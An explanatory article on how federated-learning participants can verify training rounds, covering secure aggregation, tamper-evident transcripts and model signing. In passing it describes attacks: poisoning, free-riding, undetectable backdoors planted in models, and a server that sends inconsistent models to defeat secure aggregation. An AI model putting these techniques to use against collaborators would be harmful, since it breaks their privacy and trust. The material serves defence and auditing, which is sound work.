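# How Federated Learning Participants Can Audit Contributions and the Models They Receive

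## How federated learning works and what participants cannot see

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data at home. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the data. Ordinarily, someone first gathers all the data in one place. In federated learning, the parties send parameters instead of data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, for instance a keyboard that learns to predict the next word without anyone uploading their messages. Hospitals and banks also want it because law or confidentiality often stops them from pooling their records, and a single hospital may see too few cases of a disease to train a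 useful model.

Each organisation receives a model that it helped to train but could not observe being trained. McMahan and colleagues conceded in that first paper that federated learning still requires "some trust of the server". How much trust is needed, and in whom, depends on what happens in a single training cycle.

### One training round

The *participants* (often called clients in technical papers) are the organisations that train on their own data. The *server*, often called the aggregator, collects and combines their results. One cycle of training and combining is a *round*, which runs as follows.

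1. The server sends the current shared model to every participant, with instructions for training it.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records for an agreed number of passes, which moves the parameters away from the values it received.
3. Each participant sends its result to the server. It can send the whole retrained model or only the change in each parameter. This change is the *update*. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to verify federated learning, note that many systems prefer to send the change because it can save traffic.
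4. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The server sends the new shared model to everyone, and the next round begins.

The usual rule for step 4 is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In terms of updates it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $K$ is the number of participants, $\Delta_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant holds, and $n$ is the total number of records. The original paper averages whole models instead of updates, which gives the same result because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one.

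Participants' updates are weighted by record count so that every record counts equally, regardless of who holds it. The average error over all $n$ records equals the average of the participants' own errors, weighted by their record counts. So if each participant takes one small step that reduces the error on its own data, the weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that training on the pooled data would have taken. The match is no longer exact when participants take many local steps before reporting, but this speeds up training. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the one-step method.

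Participants also have to start the round from the same model. The same paper reports an experiment that trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

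Three hospitals will serve as the running example, and a single parameter is enough to follow the arithmetic. Hospital A holds 1,000 records and submits an update of 0.2. Hospital B holds 3,000 and submits 0.4. Hospital C holds 6,000 and submits 0.1. The correct average is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.2 + 3{,}000 \times 0.4 + 6{,}000 \times 0.1}{10{,}000} = \frac{200 + 1{,}200 + 600}{10{,}000} = 0.20$$

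If the server ignored the record counts, the average would be 0.23. Each hospital declares its own count, so if B claimed 30,000 records while submitting the same 0.4, the weighted average would rise to about 0.35.

### Who sees what

In the plain version of the round, the server receives the updates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, each with the name of the hospital that sent it. Each hospital sees only its own update and the model the server sends back.

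| | Server, plain version | Server, with secure aggregation | Each hospital, in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | None | None | Its own |
| Single updates | All of them | None | Its own |
| Sum of the updates | Yes | Yes | Only as the change in the model it receives |
| The combining step | Carries it out | Carries it out | No |
| The model as sent to the others | Yes | Yes | No, only its own copy |

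The items in the right-hand column make auditing difficult. Suppose the server left out the weights and returned 0.23. Hospital A knows that it sent 0.2, but it has nothing else that would show 0.23 is wrong. Nor could A tell if B had received a different model. Testing the received model's accuracy is of limited help, since a wrongly combined model can still predict quite well. Rizzini and colleagues similarly complain that practitioners judge federated learning in general by outcomes such as accuracy, which are of little use for settling a dispute between organisations that distrust one another.

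The updates that the server receives can reveal some of the data used to compute them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model that has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the user typed. A hospital model with a separate parameter for each diagnosis code would leak data in the same way. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns organisations not to assume that the exchanged data or the finished model are anonymous.

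### How secure aggregation hides single updates

To compute the average, the server needs only two totals: the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its record count, and the sum of the counts. *Secure aggregation* is a protocol that gives the server such totals but not the individual values behind them. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues, two participants agree on a random number, called a mask, and keep it secret from the server. One adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so each masked value looks like noise, but the mask cancels in the sum.

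Two masks are enough to show this with the three hospitals. A and B agree on the mask 73,518, and B and C agree on 41,906. All arithmetic wraps around at 100,000, so −1 becomes 99,999.

| Hospital | Update × records | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | + 73,518 | 73,718 |
| B | 1,200 | − 73,518 + 41,906 | 69,588 |
| C | 600 | − 41,906 | 58,694 |
| Sum | 2,000 | 0 | 202,000, which wraps to 2,000 |

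Dividing 2,000 by the 10,000 records gives 0.20, as before. Because the values wrap around and the hospitals draw each mask evenly from the whole range, 73,718 is just as likely to come from a true value of 200 as from any other, so the server learns nothing from it. Real updates are decimals, so participants scale them and round them to whole numbers before masking.

In the full protocol, A and C also share a mask that B does not know. Without it, B would know every mask, and B and the server's operator could together uncover the updates of both A and C. The shared mask limits them to the sum of those two updates. In a consortium this small, masking cannot protect a hospital's update if the other two collude with the operator, because they can subtract their own updates from the total.

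A mask needs one value per model parameter, possibly millions, so each pair of participants shares a short secret seed that both expand into the same long mask. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that this raises traffic to 1.73 times the unmasked amount for about a thousand users and a million parameters. Later protocols pair each participant with only some of the others, which according to *DisAgg* (2026) reduces the server's workload from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ participants. A consortium of ten hospitals has only 45 pairs, so it gains little from using fewer.

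Dropped connections are harder to deal with. If C goes offline before sending its value, the mask 41,906 stays in the sum and makes it wrong. Participants therefore give each other fragments of their secrets in advance, so that those who remain can jointly rebuild the missing masks. But an operator could claim that C dropped out when its message was only late, collect the fragments, and uncover C's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this by adding a second, private mask for every participant. The others will help remove either a participant's shared masks or its private mask, but not both.

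Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that with secure aggregation, the server still sees each round's total, which may itself leak information, and that the protocol cannot enforce well-formed inputs. If hospital B submits 4.0 instead of 0.4, the average rises to 1.28. The server cannot tell which hospital caused the rise, because the masks that protect B's patients also hide B's submission, even if B is cheating.

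### Phones, consortia and dishonest parties

Many of these methods come from networks of phones, where conditions differ from those among hospitals. Avent and colleagues call training among organisations *cross-silo* and training across devices such as phones *cross-device*. They put a typical cross-silo consortium at 2 to 100 organisations and a cross-device network at up to ten billion devices. A phone has no lasting identifier and will probably take part in a training task only once, and at least one in twenty phones can be expected to drop out in each round. A hospital is known by name, is almost always online, and can take part in every round.

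Some attacks are harder when participants' identities are known. Phones can reach one another only through the server, so its operator could insert itself into the exchange of secret keys, or surround one real phone with simulated ones and subtract their updates from the sum to isolate the real phone's update. Hospitals can exchange keys by some other route, and anyone inventing a hospital would have to convince the other members that it exists. Known members also risk their reputations if they are caught cheating. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *SoK*, an earlier survey of verification in the consortium setting, assume that organisations care about this risk and will cheat only where the others cannot detect it. If they are right, the ability to detect cheating would by itself prevent much of it.

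In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of consortia of this kind. They found that adoption is still limited and that trust between the organisations is one of the obstacles. One interviewee from a platform company thought the bottlenecks were more often organisational or contractual than technical.

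How much protection a consortium needs depends on the misconduct it expects. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives to learn about the others. A *malicious* party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Korneev and Ramon place a *forger* between the two, who falsifies data but otherwise follows the rules. A security guarantee holds only against the behaviour its designers assumed, so that assumption is worth checking first. The masking described above protects against an honest-but-curious operator. To protect against an operator who lies about dropouts, Bonawitz and colleagues raise the share of users whose fragments are needed to rebuild a secret from just over half to two thirds.

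A malicious operator can also send participants different versions of what should be the same model, which is called *equivocation*. According to *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the operator does this to infer something about participants' data by comparing how their updates vary with the version they receive.

Participants can also misbehave by *poisoning* the shared model, which means corrupting it through manipulated data or updates. B's 4.0 would be a crude example. A poisoner may want to ruin the model or bias it in a way that suits them.

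A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it.

*Free-riding* means taking the shared model while contributing no real training. A participant might return the old model with a little noise added to avoid the computation that training requires. If participants are competitors, suspicion of free-riding alone may discourage honest ones from contributing.

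### Tools for producing evidence

A few standard tools from cryptography, hardware and statistics recur in the methods for checking all this.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a model of many gigabytes.

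A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly this message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

A *commitment* fixes a hidden value so that its owner cannot change it later unnoticed. It reveals nothing about the value until the owner opens it. Hashing a value such as 0.4 by itself would not keep it hidden, because someone could hash every plausible number until one matched. The owner therefore combines the value with a random one before hashing.

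A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Hospital B could prove that its committed update lies between −1 and 1 without disclosing that the update is 0.4. A proof of a false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded. The isolation is imperfect, and Rizzini and colleagues note that recent attacks on processor designs often weaken it.

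*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one participant's whole dataset, can change what a computation releases. Adding or removing that data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. To achieve this, participants or the server add random noise. Unlike the masks in secure aggregation, this noise does not cancel in the sum, so the shared model usually loses some accuracy.

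## What participants need the right to verify

A cryptographic proof or an attestation supports one specific statement, so a consortium has to decide which statements its members may demand evidence for, based on what can go wrong. A participant can submit an update it never trained, train on different data than it promised, or exaggerate its record count. The server can leave out an update, replace it, or insert one that nobody sent. Korneev and Ramon give these as the three ways to falsify a sum. The server can also send different models to different hospitals. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) adds that a self-interested server may break the agreed rules when it measures contributions and pays participants.

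### Why accuracy is not evidence of an honest process

Suppose the server drops hospital A's update from the running example. The average of B's and C's updates is (1,200 + 600) / 9,000 = 0.20, which is also the correct average of all three. The released model is identical to the one A should have received, so no test of the model could reveal that A's update was left out. A might still lose credit for its work, and in another round the same omission would change the result.

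Most deviations do change the parameters and may lower the accuracy, but no hospital knows what accuracy an honest round would have reached.

Deliberate tampering can be even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody can feasibly find it by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. The altered model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid digital signature, and finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. Hospitals also hold the model's parameters and can inspect them. The paper proves that a backdoor can escape this inspection too, but only for certain training methods that use randomly drawn features of the input. It therefore doesn't settle whether inspection would find a backdoor in a typical hospital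 model, but it does show that passing every test cannot prove a model was trained honestly.

### Seven claims about a round

Rizzini and colleagues start from a written specification that the parties agree on before training. It states the starting model, the local training procedure, the conditions an update must meet, the rule for combining updates, and any privacy measures. The parties log each step in a *transcript*, an append-only record of submissions, admissions, combinations and released models. A *claim* is a statement that a recorded step complied with the specification, and its evidence must let a checker answer yes or no. Of the seven claims, four concern participants and three concern the server.

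*Data binding* means that a participant fixed its dataset before training and that its submission refers to that dataset. Hospital B, for instance, would commit to its 3,000 records. The commitment can also cover rules for using the data, such as leaving out patients who withdrew consent.

*Correct local training* means that the participant computed its update by running the agreed procedure on the current shared model.

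An *admissible update* stays within agreed limits, such as a required number of parameters and a set range for each value. A range of −1 to 1 would exclude an update of 4.0 from B.

*Freshness*, called uniqueness in the survey, means that the evidence belongs to this round and this starting model, so a participant cannot resubmit last month's update with last month's proof.

*Correct admission* means the server accepted exactly those submissions that passed the agreed checks. *Correct combination* means it applied the agreed rule to exactly the accepted updates and used the result to update the previous shared model. *No equivocation* means it cannot show different results to different parties, or at different times, without being detected.

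Admission also depends on each member's permissions in the consortium. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) reports that organisations often settle these through platform settings or ad hoc checks, which drift over time and are hard to audit. The paper presents a gateway that compares each request with permissions approved in advance and issues a verifiable record of the decision. So far, the gateway has been tested only on a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

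### Which claims imply others

A proof that an update is admissible does not show that someone trained it, though a consortium may be tempted to accept it as a substitute because proving training is harder. Hospital C could pick 0.1 at random from the permitted range and the proof would still pass. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes free-riders that do better than a random guess by subtracting one earlier shared model from another and submitting the difference. This looks plausible because it matches how the model recently changed.

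Proof of correct training also proves that an update is within the size limit if the training procedure requires participants to shrink oversized updates. But if the limit is a separate rule for accepting updates, an honestly trained update can still exceed it.

A hospital that proves only correct training could have run the agreed procedure on invented records, while one that proves only data binding could have registered real records and then submitted any update. Together, the two claims establish that the update came from applying the agreed procedure to the registered records. A participant can still poison the model, as Rizzini and colleagues acknowledge, by committing to manipulated records and then training on them correctly.

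Freshness does not depend on an update's content, so a consortium can combine it with any other claim. It also protects participants from the server. In some schemes, participants sign their values and the server has to show that its total comes from signed values. Korneev and Ramon warn that the server can pass this check by reusing values signed in earlier rounds. If B once submitted 0.1, the server could use that in place of B's current 0.4. The average would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, and every signature would still be valid.

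A server can combine updates correctly even if it did not admit them correctly. For example, it can discard A's update and then average the other two perfectly. One proof covers both admission and combination only if it repeats the admission check on every submission. Correct combination also does not guarantee good inputs. If B submits 4.0 and no rule excludes it, 1.28 is the correct average. This matters because almost all the methods for verifying combination that Korneev and Ramon reviewed assume that participants do not cheat.

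### What the seven claims leave out

A round can satisfy all seven claims and still harm a participant. Rizzini and colleagues surveyed only training and combination, not what happens when a hospital uses the resulting model. The hospital needs to check that the model file is safe to load, since some formats can run hidden code when opened, and that the model contains no backdoor or dangerous weakness.

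The hospital also needs to know whether the model exposes its patients' data. If the specification requires noise for differential privacy, the server can prove that it added the agreed amount, but this proof doesn't show whether that amount protects patients well enough.

Credit for contributions raises a similar problem when payment depends on it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack called "disguised small data", in which a participant trains on a small dataset and claims it is large to earn more. Data binding might not expose this. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a participant that copies a few records until its dataset reaches the average size. A credit rule based only on volume would treat it the same as an honest participant with that many records. Participants therefore need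 to check the inputs to the credit calculation as well as the arithmetic.

Finally, a failed check must have consequences. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes accountability as the ability to identify who was responsible, inspect the evidence and justify corrective action. In some contract schemes Zhang and Yu describe, the server withholds payment from participants that do not deliver what they promised. Participants need comparable powers against the server, such as the right to refuse a model or return to an earlier one.

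They also need a way to contest an accusation. The free-rider test in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation* occasionally flagged an honest participant early in training. An unusual update may be valid, for instance if it comes from a children's hospital in a consortium whose other members treat adults.

The full list has eleven rights.

| Right to verify | Failure it detects | Evidence needed | Who can check it |
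|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | A participant swaps its dataset or breaks the rules on its use | Commitment to the dataset and a proof that refers to it | Anyone, if the proof is public |
| Correct local training | Free-riding, invented updates | Zero-knowledge proof of training, or attestation of the training code | Anyone for a public proof; those who trust the hardware maker for an attestation |
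| Admissible update | Malformed or oversized updates | Proof that the hidden update meets the limits | The server before combining; others if they receive the proof |
| Freshness | Reuse of old updates or old proofs | Round number and starting model included in the evidence | Anyone with access to the transcript and the evidence |
| Correct admission | The server drops a valid update or accepts an invalid one | Record of submissions and decisions, with the evidence for each | Each participant for its own update; an auditor, or anyone if the evidence is public, for all of them |
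| Correct combination | Wrong weights, altered or substituted updates | Proof or attestation covering the accepted updates | Participants; outsiders if the check needs no secret values |
| No equivocation | Different hospitals receive different models | One shared record that identifies the released model | Participants, by comparing their copies with the record; an auditor |
| Safe model | Backdoors, harmful code, dangerous errors | The received file and tests on the model | Each participant on its own copy; an auditor |
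| No exposure of data | The model or the exchanged messages reveal patient information | Evidence of the privacy measures, and attempts to extract data | Each participant for its own data; an auditor |
| Fair credit | Inflated contributions, wrong payments | The formula, verified inputs and a way to repeat the calculation | Participants; an auditor where the inputs are confidential |
| Consequences | The consortium ignores a failed check | Agreed remedies and a record of the action taken | Participants and an auditor |

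### Who can check, and when

Evidence that is sufficient for the server may be useless to a participant who cannot check it. The detection method in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) assumes an honest server that sees every update and can request extra information from participants. The other participants would have to trust the result the server reports. The server also could not run this test under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from it.

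Participants can do some checks alone. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) proposes that each participant hide a small backdoor in its update. If the combined model responds to the trigger, the participant has evidence that the server included its update, even under secure aggregation. The backdoor is meant to fade during later training. The check does not show whether the server treated the other updates correctly. Participants would also have to accept that everyone plants backdoors in a shared medical model.

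An appointed auditor can examine the whole round, but only if the method lets outsiders verify it. Rizzini and colleagues excluded several well-known schemes from their sample partly because verification requires secret values that a trusted authority gives to participants during setup. A regulator without those values cannot verify anything, even with a complete transcript. With attestations, the auditor must trust the hardware maker and depend on its verification service.

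Evidence that anyone can check is the most useful kind in a dispute, and it is becoming available for aggregation rules more complicated than a plain average. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lets a server prove publicly that it excluded outlying updates by the agreed rule and combined the rest correctly. The server still sees every update, but the public proof hides which participants it excluded and how many, partly so that attackers cannot learn how to stay just inside the limit. A hospital therefore could not learn from the proof that the server had rejected its honest update, and would need a separate right to be told.

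If the server checks B's 4.0 before accepting the round, it can reject the update before it affects the shared model. If an auditor finds the problem a month later, every round since then has built on the bad model, and the consortium may have to return to an earlier version and train again. Later checks are still useful because some proofs take too long to wait for in each round, and an outside auditor may only arrive after a dispute. These checks depend on the parties having kept the evidence.

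One check at the start is not enough, because a participant that trains honestly at first and stops later would escape it. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that early research on free-riders concentrated on the setup phase and the first rounds. Spot checks throughout training are an alternative to checking every round, provided participants cannot prepare for them. In TrustFL, a scheme that Zhang and Yu describe, participants must commit to which rounds they have completed before they learn whether the server will check them.

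### How many systems support each claim

Rizzini and colleagues counted how many of 13 research systems support each of their seven claims and rated how easy each claim is to implement, with 5 as the easiest.

| Claim | Systems, out of 13 | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 10 | 2 |
| Correct local training | 6 | 1 |
| Admissible update | 5 | 3 |
| No equivocation | 3 | 5 |
| Data binding | 2 | 4 |
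| Correct admission | 2 | 4.5 |
| Freshness | 1 | 5 |

The four claims that the survey rates as easiest are supported by the fewest systems. The survey describes these ratings as qualitative and subjective. The sample is also narrow, because seven systems use zero-knowledge proofs, six use trusted hardware, and the survey leaves out all other cryptographic methods. The counts therefore describe a selection of research designs and are weak evidence of what working consortia use.

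Some of the counts are also debatable. Elsewhere, the survey lists three systems with verifiable data use instead of two, and more than one with defences against replayed updates. The six systems counted under correct local training include SecureFL, which protects the training of only the model's last layers.

The survey concludes that no system offers all four easy claims, yet its overhead comparison lists one system, VerifiableFL, under all seven claims. VerifiableFL relies on modified trusted hardware that, according to Rizzini and colleagues, no commodity product yet provides.

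## Tamper-evident records and the identity of the received model

Participants can check for freshness and equivocation using little more than hashes, signatures and a shared record, called the transcript. Most other evidence refers to this transcript. A proof that the server combined the updates correctly is of little use to hospital A unless A also knows which updates, starting model and result the proof covers.

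### What the transcript contains

The transcript starts with a setup entry that holds the training specification and a hash of the initial model. Each round then adds entries, which in round 12 of the running example would be the following.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Round identifier | Round 12 of this training run |
| Specification | Hash of the agreed training specification |
| Starting model | Hash of the model released in round 11 |
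| Submissions | For each hospital: its name, a commitment to its update, its record count and its signature |
| Admitted set | A, B and C |
| Result | Commitment to the combined update, and the weights used (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) |
| Released model | Hash of the new shared model |

The specification should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the round. GovTech Singapore's guide *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* lists details to specify: the number of rounds and local passes, how the server selects and weights participants, what happens when one drops out, and whether secure aggregation is on. It also recommends recording the code version and an earlier model to return to if the new one is faulty.

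The transcript can contain commitments instead of the updates themselves. With secure aggregation, the entry can refer to the masked submission instead. But a commitment is only useful later if the hospital has kept what it committed to. If B deletes its update, an auditor has nothing to compare with the record.

### How binding an entry to its round stops replay

Each hospital signs its whole entry, including the round identifier, the specification hash and the starting model's hash. Suppose B submitted 0.1 in round 8, and the server tries to reuse it in round 12. B's signature covers "round 8" and the hash of the round 7 model. If the server leaves these unchanged, anyone can see that the entry belongs to round 8. If it changes them, the signature no longer matches. The same check catches B if it resends old work to avoid training.

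The identifier has to change whenever training restarts, because two training runs can both have a round 12. The starting model's hash usually distinguishes rounds with the same number. But if the consortium finds a bad update and returns to the model from round 8, it will run round 9 twice from the same starting model, and the hash will be the same both times.

This protection takes little time. The survey by Rizzini and colleagues reports timings for VerifiableFL, the system based on modified trusted hardware, with four participants training GPT-2, a small language model. Evidence of freshness took about 0.7 seconds per participant in each round, while evidence of correct training took 866 seconds.

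### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

Signatures don't stop the server from quietly deleting an old entry. A simple remedy is to include the previous entry's hash in each entry. Changing entry 40 then changes its hash, which changes entry 41, and so on to the end, so anyone who kept the latest hash would notice. But checking entry 40 this way requires every later entry, while a *Merkle tree* requires only a few hashes.

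Suppose eight hospitals make submissions, numbered 1 to 8. The server builds the tree as follows.

1. It hashes each submission, which gives $h_1$ to $h_8$.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$.
4. It hashes the last pair. The result is the *root*, which the server signs and publishes.

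Hospital 3 wants to confirm that the tree contains its submission. It computes $h_3$ itself and asks the server for three other hashes.

| Hospital 3 already has | The server supplies | Hospital 3 computes |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_{34}$ |
| $h_{34}$ | $h_{12}$ | $h_{1234}$ |
| $h_{1234}$ | $h_{5678}$ | The root |

If the last value equals the published root, the submission is in the tree. The three supplied hashes, at 32 bytes each, form a 96-byte *inclusion proof*. To fake one for a missing submission, the server would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible in practice.

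Doubling the number of submissions adds only one hash to the proof. With 1,024 submissions, a hospital needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, whereas the full list of hashes would take 32,768 bytes.

A consortium of ten hospitals hardly needs this saving. Over 500 rounds it would produce 5,000 submissions, whose hashes fit in 160 kilobytes, so every member can store the whole list. The tree is more useful for proving to an outsider that an entry is in the log. Hospital A could do this for a regulator by handing over its own entry and at most 13 hashes, without disclosing anyone else's entry.

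A also needs to know that the server has not altered older entries since A last looked. Suppose A saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The server sends A a *consistency proof* made up of the hashes $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. A hashes $h_{1234}$ with $h_{56}$ and compares the result with the saved root. A then hashes $h_{56}$ with $h_{78}$, combines the result with $h_{1234}$, and compares the outcome with the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged and the server has only added entries after them. The proof works only if A saved the old root itself, because a server that rewrites the log could also invent a matching old root.

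Even so, the server could keep two logs and show one to A and the other to B. Each log would pass every check described so far. The hospitals can detect this only by comparing roots.

### Why a server might send different models

The same trick with models can defeat secure aggregation. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can recover a single participant's update from the total by sending different participants different models in the same round. Each hospital's masks would work as designed, but the server would still learn that A's update was 0.2.

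Secure aggregation assumes that the server cannot control what honest participants put into the sum. This assumption fails in federated learning because each participant computes its update from the model the server sent. The attack therefore works against any secure aggregation protocol, even a perfect one. It takes one round, and adding more participants does not weaken it.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested a less noticeable version, which reveals whether a participant's training batch contained a particular record. On standard image collections, its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and never fell below 96%. An operator who already had a copy of a patient's scan could use such an attack to learn whether that patient's data was at hospital A.

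A cannot detect either attack alone. Noise for differential privacy does not help if the server is supposed to add it, because a malicious server can leave it out. If participants add the noise themselves, it can hide details of their data, but the server still knows whose data the result describes.

### How one hash exposes it

To prevent this, every hospital checks before training that it received the same model as the others. The server records the model's hash in the log, and each hospital hashes its own copy. If A's hash does not match the one in the log, A refuses to train. A check at the end of the month would still prove that the server cheated, but by then the server would have the total it wanted.

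The hospitals also have to be sure they are reading the same log. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that participants send one another signed hashes of the model they received. If participants already know each other's public keys, these messages can pass through the server, because it cannot alter a signed hash without being detected. The extra messages in each round are a small burden for ten hospitals but a larger one for phones.

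Their other proposal builds the check into the masks. Each pair of participants computes its mask from the shared secret and the model they received, so the masks cancel only if both received the same model. In the earlier example, A added 73,518 and B subtracted the same number. If B had received a different model, it might subtract 20,764 instead. The difference of 52,754 would stay in the total, and the server could not remove it without knowing the masks. This method protects A's update and needs no extra messages. However, a scrambled total does not show which model each participant received, so a consortium that wants evidence for a dispute still needs the logged hashes.

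Comparing hashes also connects the received model to the proof that the server combined the updates correctly. Pasquini and colleagues point out that verifying the sum is meaningless if the server alone then uses it to update the model, since the server could prove one result and send out a model based on another.

This does not help if the server sends the same harmful model to everyone. It also does not suit asynchronous training, in which participants work at their own pace and the server deliberately combines updates computed from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues say that finding an efficient solution for such cases is an open problem.

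### Where to keep the log

The log can be replicated, with every member keeping a full copy and signing the latest root after each round. It can also be a permissioned ledger, where approved organisations run computers that must agree on every new entry. A public blockchain works similarly, but anyone can take part and read the entries.

| | Who can rewrite history | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
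| Replicated log | All members acting together; one member can change only its own copy | Storage and a signature per round | Only members see the entries |
| Permissioned ledger | Enough of the approved operators to control the agreement process | Running and maintaining the ledger's computers | Members and operators see the entries |
| Public blockchain | Only someone who gains control of the network itself | A fee for every entry | Everyone sees the entries, permanently |

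Fees on a public blockchain depend mostly on what the consortium uses it for. The survey by Rizzini and colleagues distinguishes a passive role, in which the chain only stores records, from an active role, in which programs on the chain, called smart contracts, also check proofs. Ethereum, a public blockchain, measures this work in units called gas. According to the survey, the system zkFL used about 20,000 gas to record a 32-byte commitment to the model. Another system, zkFDL, used 1.4 million gas to check a proof that ten participants' contributions were combined correctly, and 1.8 million for twenty participants.

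Most of the blockchain systems in the survey use the active role. Two of the survey's four authors work at Horizen Labs, a company that runs a blockchain for checking proofs. The company's *Verifiable Federated Learning* (2026) advertises a price of $0.0003 for checking the proof of a light computation, but acknowledges that costs rise with the number of participants and the complexity of what they prove.

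A public chain also reveals information even when it stores only hashes. Outsiders can see when the consortium trains and perhaps how many members contributed, and nobody can delete the entries later.

For a consortium of named hospitals, a replicated log will usually be enough. Its main weakness is that all the members could agree to rewrite earlier entries, which matters to a regulator or a new member who has no old copy. The consortium can address this by occasionally depositing the latest root with an outside auditor or on a public blockchain. A single 32-byte root commits to every entry before it, so a deposit every few weeks costs very little.

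### A true record of a false statement

A log proves what someone recorded, but not that it was true. If B exaggerates its record count, the log will still preserve B's signed claim, and the server can likewise record the hash of a wrongly combined model. Rizzini and colleagues therefore treat an auditable record as necessary but insufficient, and require separate evidence that each recorded step followed the rules. The log does make lying riskier, because B cannot later deny what it declared.

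Disputes over missing entries are harder to settle than disputes over false ones. Suppose A sends its update and the server claims that it never arrived. A has no inclusion proof, but a hospital that had sent nothing wouldn't have one either. In Rizzini and colleagues' procedure, each participant therefore writes its own submission to the transcript as well as sending it to the server. A signed receipt from the server would also work, because A could show that a log without the entry contradicts the receipt.

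### Accepting a model file

When the new shared model arrives, a hospital has to establish who sent it, whether it is the model recorded in the log, and whether it is safe to open. The hospital should establish the first two before loading the file, because hidden code can run during loading.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for the signature, its Model Signing specification, in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list. Covering every file matters because a model usually consists of several files, and someone could change its behaviour by altering a settings file while leaving the parameters alone. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not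 change the model. Organisations can use their existing keys and certificates, or Sigstore, a service that spares them from managing long-lived keys.

In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group responsible for the signing software, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that version 1.1 had appeared in about October 2025 and 1.2 was due soon. Version 2 is meant to gather other signed statements about a model, such as test results, into one file. The group had first proposed putting each statement on its own line, but Maruseac noted that somebody could then delete a line. Hash chains and Merkle trees solve this problem in a transcript.

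A valid signature shows who issued the model, but it does not rule out equivocation, in which a dishonest server signs different models for different participants. The server can also resend last month's model with its genuine signature. The hospital therefore also has to compare the file's hash with the log entry for the current round. This check works only if the server sends everyone exactly the same bytes. Two files with the same parameters can have different hashes if they store them in a different order or number format, so the specification should define the exact file format.

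The file format also determines what can happen when the hospital opens the model. Many Python machine-learning programs save models with a tool called pickle, whose files can contain code that runs when they are loaded. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers a restricted loading option, `weights_only=True`, which its documentation presented as safe, according to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that an attacker could run code on the victim's machine even with this option on. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in version 2.6.0.

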